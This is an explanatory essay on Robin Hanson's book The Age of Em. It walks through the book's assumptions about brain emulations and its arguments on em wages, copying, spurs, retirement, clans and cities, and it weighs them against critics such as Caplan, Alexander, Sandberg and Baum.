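# The Age of Em as a forecast: Robin Hanson's social-science description of a society of brain emulations

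## What is The Age of Em, and what does it assume?

*The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life when Robots Rule the Earth* is a nonfiction book by the American economist Robin Hanson about a future in which software copies of human brains, called "ems" (short for "brain emulations"), do almost all the work. Oxford University Press published it in hardback on 1 June 2016, and a revised paperback with four new sections and 18% more text followed on 5 June 2018. Hanson assumes that the technology exists and is cheap, then uses physics, economics, sociology and other fields to work out how ems would earn a living, how their cities would keep cool, whom they would marry and when they would retire.

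*Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* (Wescott, 2016), a profile for the Chronicle of Higher Education, describes Hanson's late move into economics. Born in Chicago in 1959, he took master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. At 34, with two young children, he quit his job for a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology. When the book came out, he was an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had spent years promoting betting markets as a way to settle policy questions, and in the book he suggests that ems might use such markets to run firms and cities.

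Hanson was making this argument long before the book. *If Uploads Come First* (1994) describes "uploads", which he later called ems, arriving before artificial intelligence designed from scratch, copying themselves and lowering wages. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) turned part of the idea into a formal growth model, and *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) presented the case to engineers in IEEE Spectrum. For the technology itself, Hanson draws heavily on a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the same Oxford institute.

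### Copying a brain without understanding it

To make an em, or whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular human brain finely enough to record its cells and the connections between them, then build a computer model that processes signals the way those cells do. By the definition in the book's *Introduction*, an em is good enough if it gives close to the same outputs as the original person for the same inputs, so one could talk with it and persuade it to do useful jobs.

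Hanson compares making an em to running an old program on a new computer. One way is to understand the program and try to write a new one that works the same way. Another is to write an emulator, software that makes the new machine look like the old one to the program, and run the program unchanged. An em applies the second approach to a brain. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview on Scientific American's blog network, that this takes three technologies: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model for every kind of brain cell of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. None of the three was good enough at the time of the interview, but he thought all of them probably would be within roughly a century.

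Horgan asked why anyone should think engineers can emulate brains when scientists can't explain them. Hanson answered that explanation comes in degrees. People already build working replacements for many body parts that they only partly understand, and the builder of an em needs to know how each cell type handles signals, but doesn't need a theory of why the whole arrangement thinks. This seems a fair answer, but it depends heavily on the cell models being accurate in everything that matters to behaviour. Hanson had already seen this problem in the 1994 essay, where he expected most near misses, models that got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, to go mad or attempt suicide.

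The transition also depends on which of the three technologies matures last. If computers come last, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scans come last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming, and if cell models come last, a narrow and unexpected one. In 2008 he guessed that computers and scans would be ready in a few decades and that cell models might well take longer. If that guess still holds, cell models will most likely come last, and people will have the least warning.

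An em, or brain emulation, would start with the memories of the person it was copied from. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson said that a new em would first need convincing that it was the emulation, because it would remember being human the day before. It would argue, get angry, fall in love and compete for status much as the original did. Most earlier writers asked whether an em would be conscious, or whether it would be the same person as the original. Hanson sets those questions aside and asks what sort of society ems would live in.

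### The assumptions

Emulation alone doesn't settle what that society looks like. Hanson gets his detail by adding further assumptions:

- Ems arrive within roughly a century, and before any other kind of software can replace human workers wholesale. Hanson reckons that ordinary AI research will by then be less than halfway to human-level ability, which would leave a substantial era of high demand for em labour. Whether emulations really would come first is a dispute of its own.
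- Copying is easy. Given blank hardware, a new em starts with exactly the same memories and skills as the old one, and the two then diverge.
- Ems can run at different speeds, plausibly from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, at a cost roughly proportional to speed. A "kilo-em" runs at 1,000 times human speed, and Hanson puts the typical em there.
- Nobody can redesign a mind. People can start an em, stop it, copy it, erase it, speed it up or slow it down. Beyond that they have only a limited set of "tweaks", small changes that they make without fully understanding how the brain works.
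- Markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and no strong global authority controls copying.
- The em economy has settled into its new pattern. Hanson concentrates on that equilibrium, which he thinks is easier to understand than the transition.

Another rule of thumb Hanson gave Fitch is to assume that a current practice nobody fully understands exists for some reason and will continue. For example, ems will probably swear because people do today.

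Hanson chooses some of these assumptions because he thinks they are the most likely and others because they are simple enough to support further analysis. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, and adds that theorists usually work this way. The assumption that ems arrive before other human-level AI is a guess about the world, while he assumes competitive markets largely because supply and demand analysis gives definite answers for them. So a reader can accept that ems are coming and still reject the society Hanson describes, for example by expecting governments to limit copying. Hanson treats legal limits on copying as one possible variation, but argues that strong limits would need global coordination and a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

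Hanson derives near-subsistence wages from cheap copying and competition, though many readers would take them for a premise. Fitch listed them among the book's parameters, along with Hanson's view that modern wealth and tolerance are a passing exception in history. Hanson replied that some items on the list were consequences of the analysis, not assumptions.

### Thirty chapters in six parts

The first part, Basics, sets out the assumptions and gives a short history of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. Hanson expects ems to bring a fourth. Physics covers hardware, speed, bodies, heat, virtual reality, and what retirement and death mean for a mind that has backups. Economics covers wages, working hours, firms, growth and careers. Organization covers cities, politics, war, law and clans (a clan is all the ems copied from the same original human). Sociology covers mating, status, religion,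 stories and psychology. The last part, Implications, covers variations on the scenario, policy, and complaints from people who read drafts.

Hanson moves from fields that rely on theory to fields that rely on data, and he calls much of the result "educated and often weak guesses". He also invites readers to skip around, since the sections rarely depend much on one another. A mistake about cooling pipes therefore does little damage to the chapter on religion, though nearly everything in the book would suffer if the shared assumptions were wrong.

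### A working day

Hanson scatters the details of daily life over many chapters. Put together, they make a day something like the following.

An em called John, for example, drafts contracts. He belongs to one of the thousand or so clans that earn most of the wages, and everyone knows each of these clans by a single name. He is subjectively 80 years old, close to his most productive age. He starts the day without hunger or illness and goes to a virtual office whose window shows sunlit spires above green boulevards. Physically, he is a process running on a rack of hardware in a hot, dense city where pipes for cooling and transport fill about half the volume. He and his colleagues were created together as copies of an existing team, and he also spends most of his free time with them. No humans work there because they can't compete with ems for wages. Most humans live far from the em cities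 on the returns from their investments.

At the start of the day John makes several "spurs", which are copies of himself for short tasks. Each has all his memories up to that moment, and many of the tasks take about an hour. One spur might check a clause while another goes through confidential accounts. By the end of the day each spur has either ended or retired to a much slower speed. The drawback is that John learns nothing from those tasks, but spurs are two or three times cheaper than the alternative. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur's ending as a stretch of work they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. John's manager runs faster than he does and so can supervise more people. John may also hear a coaching voice in his head, with advice that his clan has drawn from the lives of similar copies. He stops work after perhaps twelve hours. His pay covers the hardware, energy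 and cooling that keep him running, and little else.

At 1,000 times human speed, John's twelve-hour shift lasts 43 seconds on an ordinary clock, and a full 24-hour day lasts 86 seconds. A career of a hundred subjective years takes about five weeks. To meet John in virtual reality without noticeable delay, another kilo-em has to be within 15 kilometres of him, because a signal travelling at the speed of light covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second. John experiences this as a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction.

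John is a slightly misleading example, though, because at any one time most ems are spurs. An em more commonly finds itself at work with a single task to do, which it remembers agreeing to.

### Forecast, scenario or conditional forecast?

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, ideally with a probability attached. A scenario is a consistent picture of how things might go, and its author need not think it likely. A conditional forecast is a claim about what would happen if a stated assumption came true, such as "If the dam breaks, the water will reach the town within an hour." This claim can be correct even if the dam is sound, so showing that the dam is sound does not refute it. Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one requires the probability of the assumption as well. For example, the chance that ems arrive and earn low wages is the chance that they arrive times the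 chance that they earn low wages if they arrive.

When Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, Hanson accepted neither label. He said that he had taken one very specific scenario, which may not happen, and shown how much detail standard theories could supply about it. He argued that if the future is important enough for a hundred books exploring scenarios, then each scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening deserves its own. He described his method more precisely to Fitch, saying that he defines a scenario by a set of assumptions and then makes predictions given those assumptions. By that description, the book is a scenario and most of its claims are conditional forecasts.

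Hanson doesn't always keep to this. In the *Introduction* he makes an ordinary forecast, which he calls a guess, that the first robots able to replace human workers wholesale will be ems and will arrive within a century or so. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that he was just trying to describe "a likely scenario", which is a much stronger claim than a one percent threshold supports. Wescott reports that Hanson gives odds of under one in a thousand that everything in the book comes true, and a conditional 30 percent chance that the analysis proves useful. Others have dropped the conditions altogether. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank where Hanson gave a talk on the book, billed it as a "bold prediction" that the age of em is not far off.

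The distinction affects which criticisms count against which claims. Evidence that emulation is very distant, or that governments would ration copies, makes Hanson's world less likely to arrive. It gives no reason to think he is wrong about what would follow if his assumptions held, though it makes those conditional forecasts less useful. An argument that ems would refuse twelve-hour days even in a competitive market would count against the conditional forecasts themselves, however soon emulation arrived.

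## How would cheap copies of workers change wages and working lives?

Most of the book's picture of working life depends on one conditional forecast, that ems would earn little more than it costs to run them. Hanson bases this forecast on ordinary supply and demand.

### From one contract lawyer to a million

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with no job and no possessions. She would plausibly agree if she expected the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages were well above that minimum, she would agree even if the copy had to start out owing money for its hardware.

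Suppose, for illustration, that an em costs $100 a year to run and a contract lawyer earns $300. A lender can pay for a new copy of a lawyer, collect up to $200 a year from it and still leave it enough to live on, so lenders keep funding copies. It makes little difference whether the lender is a bank, an employer or the lawyer herself. But clients hire lawyers for their most valuable contracts first, so each extra lawyer does work worth a bit less than the last, and the wage falls for everyone in the trade, including lawyers who refuse to make copies. New copies stop paying for themselves once the wage falls to about $100, or to the lowest wage any lawyer will accept, if that is higher. By then there are far more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same lawyer.

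Hanson gave a fuller version of the sum in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview from when he was writing the book. The wage for each type of job would fall to:

hardware and running costs + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra pay gets two productive ems to compete for the job

The hardware term is by far the largest. It includes energy and cooling, which Hanson expects to cost about as much as renting the hardware itself. Copying makes the training cost per worker very small. If training costs $20,000 and the career lasts 100 years, it adds $200 a year to the pay of a single worker, but only 20 cents a year each if 1,000 copies share it. Speed has little effect on the cost of a subjective year. In this example, a kilo-em would cost about $100,000 per calendar year, but it would live 1,000 subjective years in that time,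 at the same $100 each.

Hanson's argument has two conditions, set out in a passage of the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib on release day. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. That can be a small number of ems, since a few willing lawyers can fill an entire profession as long as they don't conspire to keep wages up. A government could break the second condition with a minimum wage. Hanson told io9 that this could work, but that it would handicap any place that tried it, and that businesses would evade it with hidden copies unless enforcement was draconian.

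Hanson expects differences in pay to mostly vanish as well, though not necessarily differences in wealth. Smarter or healthier workers earn more today partly because they are scarce, and no type of em needs to be scarce. Pay would still vary to cover the cost of training for particular jobs. But a lawyer would cost about as much to employ as a janitor, so firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

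In his chapter summary, Hanson puts almost all wages within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time 1,000 humans have become competing ems and 1,000 useful mind tweaks exist. Bayesian Investor asked in *Book review* whether he meant 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent. A reply under the review, evidently from Hanson, guessed that 10 percent was typical. If hardware costs $100, the typical wage would then be $110, while the factor of four allows up to $400. The two statements are compatible, but an em with $300 to spare would live very differently from one with $10, and unfortunately the book left readers to ask which to expect.

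Bayesian Investor also doubted that "poor" is the right word. One could equally call ems rich people with high living expenses, since a virtual penthouse costs them almost nothing and they spend most of their income on the hardware that runs them. This seems right about goods, but ems would still have little free time, because an em at near-subsistence wages can't afford to stop working for long.

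### Malthus with copies instead of births

Economists call this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than total output. In his model, better pay lets families raise more children, who grow up and compete for work, and pay drops until parents can only just replace themselves. Caplan called the model a "colossal failure" for biological humans, but agreed that it applies once people can copy minds like software.

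A child needs about two decades of care and then individual training, while a copy can start work as soon as a factory has built its hardware. But the time it takes to raise workers can't be the only reason that wages rose. In the 1994 essay, Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. If all nine survive and a generation takes 25 years, such a population doubles every 11 or 12 years, faster than the world economy, which doubles in about 15. So humans could already have enough children to drive wages down, but they mostly choose not to.

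Hanson answers that selection acts on those choices. If children inherited the wish for a very large family, people with that wish would eventually dominate the human population. But this takes many generations, and the world is changing too fast for selection to catch up. With copying, a generation takes as long as building a computer, and each copy starts with exactly the same attitude as its original to being one of many copies.

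Hanson distinguishes two limits at which wages could stop falling. At a "values limit", almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At a "subsistence limit", ems are so poor that cutting their living costs further would lower their productivity too much for them to cover even the reduced costs. Hanson concedes that today's values would stop the fall early, because few people who would make productive ems would now work for subsistence pay. But he expects values to change, because the ems most willing to work for little would make the most copies, and investors would seek them out first as the most likely to repay a loan.

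### What would all these ems be for?

Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's posts, thought there was something "very uneconomic" about this. On 7 June 2016 he asked on Econlib what the ems were producing, and why. He asked whether it was goods for the retired humans, computers and power plants to house more ems, or entertainment for ems who had no time to enjoy it. Two days later Hanson replied that the em era is a subsistence economy, and that such an economy mostly produces the minimum required to subsist. For ems that means computers, energy, cooling, structure and communication.

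This explains what would happen but not why, and Woolsey returned to the question in a comment under a later Econlib post. He argued that Malthus's model works because people have a drive that produces children, and nothing similar produces ems. Being able to copy software for free is no reason to build more hardware. People build hardware for some purpose, then copy as much software as that purpose needs. If most of society's resources ended up housing as many ems as possible, and nobody wanted that, it would look to him like a massive market failure. He also asked why biological humans would allow it if they owned everything. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, said that work on solar power or cancer would go much faster with a million times as many people on it. That's a good reason to want a lot of ems, but not to keep adding them until they earn only enough to live on.

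Hanson didn't reply in that thread, but the 1994 essay contains most of an answer. The population can grow large without anyone wanting it to. Suppose one more em would cost $100 a year and earn $110. An investor who wants the $10 will fund it, however many ems already exist. Other investors do the same, and eventually most of the economy's output goes to running ems, just as most of a farming economy's output went to feeding farmers. Hanson even expects that ems who make copies merely because they like having them will lose out in the long run, since selection favours the best return on investment rather than the largest number of copies.

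The answer depends on investors reinvesting a good part of their returns. Some would prefer to spend them, but those who reinvested would own a growing share of the economy. Woolsey's question about the human owners is harder to dismiss, because people who dislike the result could use governments to restrict copying. Hanson assumes that no authority is strong enough to do so. Whether the result would happen and whether it would be a market failure are separate questions.

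### The same few people in every job

A firm that needs a thousand programmers today has to hire a thousand different people, most of whom aren't the best. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that a firm hiring ems could find one very good, hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. A worse programmer couldn't compete by accepting lower pay, because every em needs about the same hardware, however talented it is. When the best em earns only slightly more than its hardware costs, one that is 10 percent less productive may not earn enough to cover those costs.

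Hanson estimates the size of these gaps in *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias with draft text for the paperback. He treats ability at a task as a random draw from a normal distribution and looks at the top of 10 billion draws. On average, the best is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the second best is 0.147 standard deviations behind the best. Using the spread of today's wages to convert ability into output, he finds that the best worker is four to five times as productive as the median person but only a little over 3 percent more productive than the runner-up. The two results are consistent, since if 6.4 standard deviations multiply output by 4.5, then 0.147 standard deviations add about 3.5 percent.

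Even under the strongest competition, the best em can charge for that small lead in productivity over the next clan, or take it as leisure. On a 70-hour week of ten-hour days, this comes to about 20 extra minutes a day. Hanson thinks this is an underestimate, partly because real talent has more extreme outliers than a normal distribution and partly because the top few clans could probably coordinate a little. If incomes were spaced like the fortunes of the world's richest people, about 10 percent apart, the best em could take an hour a day. The calculation relies heavily on wages being a fair measure of productivity, which is doubtful at the very top, but it explains why ems at "subsistence" could still have a little to spare. Hanson told Overcoming Bias commenters that the typical em would have this much leisure, since almost every em would be a copy of the best person for its job.

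The book gives most wages to the 1,000 most productive clans, while in a talk on the book Hanson said that most ems would probably be copies of the few hundred most productive humans. Either way the typical em would be about as elite as a Nobel laureate or an Olympic champion is today. It wouldn't necessarily be someone who is eminent now, though. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to take people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to favour young people who can still learn a lot. If scanning stayed expensive compared with copying, the first few dozen ems might fill almost every job before equally talented people got in. (Whether employers would also select for docility is a separate dispute.)

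### Spurs and the rested trunk

Part of the cost of an ordinary worker is paying for the hours off. An em who works for eight hours and rests for 16 uses 24 hours of hardware for eight hours of work. A spur that works for eight hours and then ends uses only eight, so each hour of work costs a third as much, as Hanson told io9. For an em with a twelve-hour working day, the saving is a factor of two, which is presumably why the book's figure is "two or three".

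The em that rests and goes on to the next day is sometimes called the trunk, and the spurs branch off from it. In the talk, Hanson described a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day, when he was fresh, someone made a thousand copies of him. Each copy did a two-hour job, and one went on to the next day. Hanson said this plumber is objectively working over 99 percent of the time. The figure is 98.9 percent (2,000 hours of work out of 2,022) if we count all 24 hours of the surviving copy's day, and over 99 percent if we leave out eight hours of sleep.

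Alexander's versions on Slate Star Codex are more extreme. In one, a hospital stores a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep. Whenever the working surgeon tires, she finishes her operation, and the hospital deletes her and replaces her with the rested copy. In another, a trunk em spends every day on holiday while a thousand copies made each morning work for 24 hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of constant vacation and starts work in a good mood. He also suggests speeding an em up a thousand times for a week's holiday, so that it is back at work in ten minutes. This saves the employer time but not money, because running a thousand times faster also costs about a thousand times more per minute.

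The need to learn on the job limits how far firms can rely on short-lived copies. When another Econlib commenter asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task, Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A surgeon who restarted from the same morning every day would never improve or remember a patient. Forgetting also annoys colleagues, which is one reason Hanson expects firms to copy entire teams.

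Spurs also have to be willing to end. Hanson likens a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing that they won't remember the party the next day. He argues that selection would favor ems who see the end as forgetting, whether or not that view is philosophically correct. Ems who saw it as death would refuse to make spurs, cost more per hour of work, and lose their jobs to ems who didn't. The prediction requires only that some people sincerely see the end as forgetting, which seems plausible, but nobody has been able to test how those people would feel an hour before it.

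### Retiring on ten dollars

A spur that doesn't want to end could retire instead. So could an em whose mind has become too inflexible to compete, which Hanson expects to happen within a few subjective centuries. Ems could afford to retire even on near-subsistence pay because an em costs less to run at a slower speed.

Alexander gives the example of a retired em that costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved only $10. Invested at 1 percent, the savings earn $0.10 a year. Running the em at one-thousandth of normal speed also costs $0.10 a year, so the interest can cover it indefinitely. In general, the speed an em can afford forever, as a fraction of normal speed, is its yearly interest divided by its yearly cost at normal speed. Alexander says this retiree would experience a subjective week every 20 years, which is about right, since 1,000 weeks is 19 years.

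Hanson also describes a lottery in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and at retirement all of them end except one chosen at random. If 1,000 copies save $10 each, the winner has $10,000, which earns $100 a year, enough to live at full speed. The pool provides the same total subjective life as 1,000 slow retirements would, but gives it all to one em.

Political instability is a more serious worry for a slow retiree than the interest rate, because more can happen in the outside world during each day it experiences. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that war or revolution destroys its hardware. It would then last 100 calendar years on average, which is only about five subjective weeks at one-thousandth of human speed. Hanson's own timetable implies an even shorter retirement. He expects the whole em era to last perhaps a year or two, which this retiree would experience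 as about nine to 18 hours, and he declines to say what comes next. A retired kilo-em that slowed down by the same factor would do better, since it would run at human speed and experience the full year or two.

### What holds a clan together

Alexander quotes the book's description of clans as "a natural candidate unit for finance, reproduction, legal, liability, and political representation". Hanson's basic reason is that he expects a clan's members, all copies of one person, to trust each other more than family members or identical twins do. In the 1994 essay, he suggests that a lender could refuse credit to any em whose clan includes a deliberate defaulter, or could lend to the clan as a whole. A court could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them does, usually punishing them with fines, and the clan could insure itself against the fines.

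The clan also has to recover the cost of training, which affects how low wages can go. Once a lawyer is trained, another copy of her costs only its hardware. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that copies would therefore undercut each other until the wage exactly equalled the hardware cost. The reply, evidently Hanson's, was that the clan pays for training and marketing in exchange for a share of its members' wages, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt. A copy can take a new job only if the job pays enough to cover that share, so it can't accept a bare subsistence wage.

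The commenter, still unsatisfied, asked why an em would keep to a contract that tells it to choose death over a low wage, and what the clan could threaten it with. A single defector willing to copy itself freely would eliminate the clan's margin. Hanson's reply shows that surviving clans must have solved this problem, but not how. Software companies today have a similar problem with piracy, and they survive by making it inconvenient and illegal, even though it remains possible. Perhaps clans could do the same, but their pirated product would be a clever person trying to escape, and the 1994 essay already lists illicit copying as potentially a big problem. If clans failed to control it, nobody would pay to train an em, or wages would be closer to the bare hardware cost than Hanson's 10 percent figure implies.

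Another commenter doubted that members of a clan would share an interest. When a new technology appears, the cheapest plan might be to have one member learn it, switch off all the others, and replace them with copies of that member. Ems with an ordinary human wish to survive would vote against this, so a clan whose members shared control equally might be less efficient than one they didn't control.

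### Which steps need a human mind

In his talk, Hanson separates claims that apply to any kind of robot from those that depend on ems being psychologically human. The first group includes copying, the fall of wages to the cost of making another worker, the loss of skill premiums, and the tendency of one best version to fill every position of a given type. These effects need software that does the work as well as a person, hardware that factories can build quickly, and competition among its suppliers. They would apply equally to human-level AI that wasn't copied from anybody.

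The wage argument is simpler without human minds. Hanson needs some ems to be willing to copy themselves for low pay, and Woolsey questions why they would be. If the software does not decide whether it is copied, its owner does. The "wage" is then a rental price, and the owner would run another copy whenever it earned more than it cost, unless a government forbade the copying.

Hanson's conclusions about spurs, retirement and clans depend on ems having human minds. Using spurs avoids the time off that human brains need because they tire. Software that never tired would need neither time off nor a rested trunk. Slow retirement matters only for a mind that wears out and would prefer to continue. Hanson infers from human behavior both the trust that holds a clan together and the selfishness that might break it up. He also derives the 20 minutes of extra leisure from differences among the most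 talented humans. Designers of other software could in principle close a 3 percent gap by improving the runner-up.

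## How does the book turn published research into a picture of daily life?

Supply and demand may explain why ems would earn so little, but not details such as how long they work between breaks, how old they feel or where they live. For these, Hanson turns to published studies of people, and each time he needs a reason to think the finding would also hold for ems.

### Fix the assumptions, then ask what goes with them

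Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, quotes Hanson's description of his method in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson sets "defining assumptions", collects plausible arguments about "the correlations we should expect" from them, and combines these into a "self-consistent scenario". A correlation here is a tendency for one feature of a society to accompany another. For example, poor societies tend to be more religious than rich ones, so if the assumptions imply that ems are poor, Hanson has a reason to expect them to be religious.

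Hanson rules out some options because they fit badly with the rest of the picture. This is one reason he puts the typical em at 1,000 times human speed. A much slower em's job would change before its career ended, and a much faster em would notice delays in meetings across its own city.

When his arguments leave several options open, Hanson picks the most likely one if it stands out and otherwise a simple one, as he did for his assumptions. He calls the result a baseline scenario and treats it as the centre of a cluster of similar futures. This is a sensible way to choose a starting point, but it mixes conditional forecasts, the details he judged most likely, with details he chose for simplicity, which are more like the frictionless surface in a physics problem. Readers can't always tell which kind of detail they are reading.

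Hanson also tries to keep his own preferences out of the forecast. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, Hanson says he looks first for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. He thinks this breaks a taboo, because once people see an outcome as a problem for society to solve, they usually accept discussion of failure only as a way to scare others into trying harder.

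Hanson relies on what he takes to be the consensus in each scientific field, and he told Fitch that he tries to be contrarian only about the one big assumption. He concentrates on typical ems because the middle of a distribution is easier to predict than its extremes. For example, it's easier to say how long people usually sleep than how long the longest sleeper does. For the same reason, he is less sure about ordinary humans, who live at the edge of em society.

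Sandberg thinks Hanson spent too little effort on making emulation plausible, so the book looks a bit like what the critic Nordmann called "if-then ethics", in which a writer makes an outrageous assumption and then works out what follows. Nordmann considers this a waste of intellectual resources. Sandberg, who has worked on emulation for years, thinks there is a fairly strong case that it is plausible. Whether or not it is, the steps from that assumption to daily life need their own support.

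### From people today to ems

Hanson's easiest step is to assume, as a rule of thumb, that current practices continue. People say hello and goodbye when they join and leave meetings, so he expects ems to do so too. This only requires ems to be psychologically human, which they are by definition if the emulation works.

To predict em culture, Hanson cites research in which two factors account for about 70 percent of the variation in values between countries. One of these factors mainly separates rich countries from poor ones, and wealth seems to cause more individualism and self-expression. Ems are poor, so he expects them to return to values more like those of farmers, with more respect for hierarchy, honour and religion. But ems wouldn't be poor in the same way as subsistence farmers, and it is unclear which part of poverty produces farmers' values.

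Hanson suggested a possible mechanism to Fitch. Farming societies kept people in line with threats, which people with savings can more easily ignore. An em that might lose its hardware if it lost its job would be vulnerable to threats, as farmers were, even if it lived in comfort. This mechanism gives the inference more support than a correlation alone, but the inference still relies on Hanson's broader theory that modern liberal attitudes are a return to those of foragers. He called one premise of that theory "certainly questionable" but plausible enough, and Sandberg also wonders about the generalisations on farmers and foragers.

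The political scientist Paul Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, says Hanson is making a big bet that much of what social scientists know about how people behave under institutions is as universal as certain concepts in physics. In Musgrave's example, commodity markets in the Klingon Empire would work the same way as markets in Babylon. The bet seems better for some findings than for others, so it helps to follow a few from the study to the claim about ems.

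### Why tasks would take about an hour

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander quotes the book's passage on tiredness. Citing Trougakos and Hideg (2009) and Alvanchi and colleagues (2012), Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent per minute of rest. Someone who works for 100 minutes therefore loses 10 percent and needs ten minutes to recover, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. Hanson puts the time between breaks at not much more than an hour or two, and concludes that many em tasks and many spurs will last about an hour.

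The fatigue rates should carry over well. An accurate model of a human brain would tire after as many subjective minutes as a human does, so a kilo-em would need a break after a few seconds on an ordinary clock.

The inference from fatigue to the length of a task is weaker, because the two rates determine only the share of the day spent resting. Ten minutes of work followed by one minute of rest gives the same share as 100 minutes followed by ten, but keeps the worker fresher. Presumably people don't rest every ten minutes because it takes time to get back into a task, which the fatigue rates don't account for.

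Spurs have a similar problem. A tired spur can simply end, but every new spur needs some time for briefing and for reporting back. Suppose this overhead takes s minutes, and the spur then works for t minutes without a break. At Hanson's rate of fatigue, it does as much as a fresh worker would do in t − 0.0005t² minutes, and it uses t + s minutes of hardware time. Output per minute of hardware is highest when:

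t = √(s² + 2,000s) − s

With two minutes of overhead, the best spur length is 61 minutes, which closely matches Hanson's figure, but it rises to about 2.2 hours with ten minutes of overhead and about 3.6 hours with half an hour. Missing the best length also reduces output only slightly. With two minutes of overhead, a two-hour spur produces about 1.5 percent less per minute than a one-hour spur.

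Hanson writes in his chapter summary that many spur tasks take a subjective hour, but in the *Introduction* he describes a spur doing a "several hour task". Either length could be right, depending on an overhead that nobody has estimated. The fatigue research supports spurs that last hours rather than weeks fairly well, but it only weakly supports one hour as the length.

### Why most workers would be near their peak

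Hanson's evidence on age comes partly from a 2006 work by the economist David Galenson. Galenson distinguishes "experimental" artists, who work by trial and error, from "conceptual" artists, who carry out an idea they have already planned. According to figures that Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, experimental painters do their best work at about 46 to 52 and conceptual painters at about 24 to 34. The ranges for novelists are 38 to 50 for experimental writers and 29 to 40 for conceptual ones. Hanson infers that the vast majority of working ems will be near their most productive age.

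A human workforce can't consist only of people at their peak, because workers need years to gain their skills. Copying would let an em workforce come close. Suppose a clan trains one em for 40 subjective years, makes 1,000 copies, and has each copy work for ten years before it retires. The clan then gets 10,000 years of work near the peak, which is 99.6 percent of its total subjective time. This inference is strong because it would hold for almost any peak age and hardly depends on the evidence about artists. It does require that copying be cheap and that old copies make way for new ones.

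Hanson's specific ages are much less certain. In the *Introduction*, humans today peak at 40 to 50, while ems peak between 50 and a few centuries. Galenson's artists are weak evidence about a healthy mind with 150 years of experience, and an artist's best work differs from a lawyer's output on an average day. Ems accumulate experience but have no ageing body, so their peak can come that late only if much of the human decline comes from the body rather than from experience.

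Hanson expects later scans to favour young people, which can still be consistent with a peak age of 80 or more. An em scanned young could learn the em world while still flexible, then get better at a stable job for many decades.

### Why a few dense cities

The argument about cities starts from signal delay, which limits how far apart two ems can be and still meet comfortably. The greatest distance is 15,000 km divided by the ems' speed relative to a human. Two human-speed ems could therefore meet from almost anywhere on Earth. Two kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would have to be within 15 km of each other, and two ems at a million times human speed within 15 metres. These distances are upper limits, because signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum.

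The physics is solid, but it only limits how far apart ems can be if they want to meet. Hanson uses urban economics to address how many others they would want to meet. People and firms gain from being near one another, but traffic congestion helps limit how large a city can usefully get. Ems could meet in virtual reality without moving their brains, so they would keep the gains and avoid much of the congestion. Hanson concludes that most ems will live in a few very large city-states, with cooling systems that allow densely packed hardware.

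Seth Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review for Futures, checked the book's citation for the claim that the gains from clustering would continue among ems and found a popular article about Amazon's large data centres. Baum accepts that the data centres are large and that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but points out that the size of the data centres doesn't imply that em cities would be large.

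In Hanson's own scenario, the team of John, the contract drafter, mostly socialises internally. A team like that could fit in one building anywhere. Hanson's large cities would require different teams and firms to gain a lot from being near each other. They plausibly would, since firms today do, but the signal delay doesn't prove it.

The typical speed and the size of the city also depend on each other. Hanson estimates that the typical speed is within a factor of four of 1,000, which puts the meeting distance between about 4 and 60 km. He also expects speeds to fall slowly as cities grow. A kilo-em in a city about 15 km across is therefore one of several consistent combinations. The argument that ems would cluster seems fairly good, but Hanson's figure of "a few" cities, rather than one or several hundred, is mostly a guess.

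### An ethnography with nobody to observe

Together, these inferences read like an ethnography, an account of how a group of people live by someone who has spent time among them. Hanson writes mostly in the present tense, as ethnographers often do, and reports that ems enjoy visiting nature but prefer cheaper virtual visits. The *Introduction* opens by quoting Herodotus, who described the customs of foreign peoples, on how everyone thinks their own customs are the best. Hanson said one sign of success would be a description that sounded more like a typical history text or business casebook than a comic book. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, thought Hanson had succeeded.

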